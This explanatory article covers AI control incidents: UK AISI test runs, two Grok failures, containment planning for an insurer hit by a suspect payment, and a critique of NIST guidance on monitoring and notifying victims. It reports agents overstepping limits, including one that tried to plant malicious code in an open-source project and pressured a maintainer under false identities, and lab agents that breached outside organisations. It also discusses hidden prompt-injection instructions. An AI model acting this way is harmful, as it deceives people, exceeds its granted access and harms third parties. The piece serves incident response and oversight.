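The frequency of control incidents is hard to estimate. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so its figure is weak evidence about ordinary products. Lebanon24 mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 1 in 23,500, but this figure includes only the incidents that the laboratory noticed and disclosed.

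### Two failures of Grok

Similar behaviour can also have very different causes, as two failures of Grok show. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users' posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In July 2025 it published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler.

According to xAI, someone changed the bot's prompt on 14 May without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. The July failure followed an update xAI made itself. For about 16 hours, old code left the bot susceptible to the posts it was answering, including those with extremist views.

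The first steps were similar. On 8 July xAI switched off the Grok bot on X to stop the harmful replies, then ran experiments to find which lines in its changed instructions had caused them. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

Later steps depended on the cause. After the May failure, xAI said it would add checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish the bot's prompts. After the July failure, it removed the old code and restructured the system. Tighter control over who can edit a prompt is a good response to an unauthorised change, but it doesn't help identify bad changes made with approval.

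By xAI's account, the May failure was a breach of integrity by someone with inside access, which would fall under Part A, and the July failure was a malfunction, which would fall under Part B. Neither fits the definition of a control incident well, because Grok was following instructions both times. Users who saw only the posts could not have told the two kinds of failure apart.

### What to do before the cause is known

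Brennen warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. She recommends that, before deployment, every system have a short-term containment plan for what to do with it in the meantime. Saul (2026) suggests preparing a decision tree that covers what staff can isolate without breaking the service and what could happen if they do nothing.

A plan like this also protects against overreaction. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't establish the scope of an incident may suspend far more than it needs to. Suppose the insurer investigates the $1,800 payment for two working weeks, or 80 hours. If it suspends the assistant entirely, its handlers and backup can process 120 of the usual 200 claims an hour, which leaves 6,400 claims waiting. If it blocks only the payment tool and handlers fall 20 payments an hour behind, 1,600 payments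 will be late. (These figures are illustrative.)

The insurer can take several steps without knowing the cause:

- cancel the assistant's access to the payment tool, and to email if the assistant can send messages there
- ask the bank to recall the $1,800, and hold other payments that the assistant has started
- save the records that an investigator would need to replay the claim
- check whether other copies of the assistant have made similar payments
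- let handlers make urgent payments themselves

If there was a hidden instruction, the insurer should search its other documents for similar text, find out who sent the invoice and expect the fraudster to try again. If there wasn't, it should check the assistant's instructions and permissions and ask the model provider whether other customers have seen the same behaviour, rather than waste time searching for a culprit. The cause also affects which authorities the insurer has to notify, and possibly whether its own insurance covers the loss. National Law Review predicts that the new definitions will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

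Some permanent repairs don't depend on the cause. Blocking the payment tool during assessments works whether or not a hidden instruction caused the incident, so the insurer can do it on the first day and finish the investigation later.

### Organisations that agents harm

The key practices mainly help the companies that run the agents. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected to this in a December 2026 TechRadar article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and writes that about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations he lists, which include Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, was training or testing an agent at the time.

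Parnes also criticises the agencies for excluding prompt injection from control incidents. This criticism is the weaker part of his argument, because an organisation can treat a prompt injection as a cybersecurity incident, and NIST plans to cover such attacks in Part A. He himself advises organisations to report a break-in by somebody else's agent as a cybersecurity incident.

His argument about monitoring is more convincing. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but they leave out the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act on other systems. An affected organisation usually can't see the agent's reasoning, which the laboratory holds, but it can see what an account did. NIST has since addressed part of this gap for organisations that deploy agents. Biometric Update describes ten NIST tenets, published on 27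 October, under which every agent should have its own identity, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter.

The agencies ask laboratories to notify the organisations their agents have compromised, including those that were not the final target. But a notification can come too late to help much. According to Parnes, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. On that schedule, Australian investigators would have had six days left to save logs from the day of the breach, and the three companies would already have lost theirs.

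Mitiga stands to gain if organisations buy more monitoring and incident response, and the estimate that the true number of cases is over 80 comes from Parnes's own tally. His point about deleted logs doesn't depend on that tally. Outside investigators might also help. ExecutiveGov reports that Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers.

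The insurer could end up in the same position as Hugging Face. If a laboratory's test agent submitted 40 invented claims through the insurer's web form, staff would probably investigate them as ordinary fraud. The laboratory's email might not arrive for four months, so the insurer should keep the form's access logs for at least a year.
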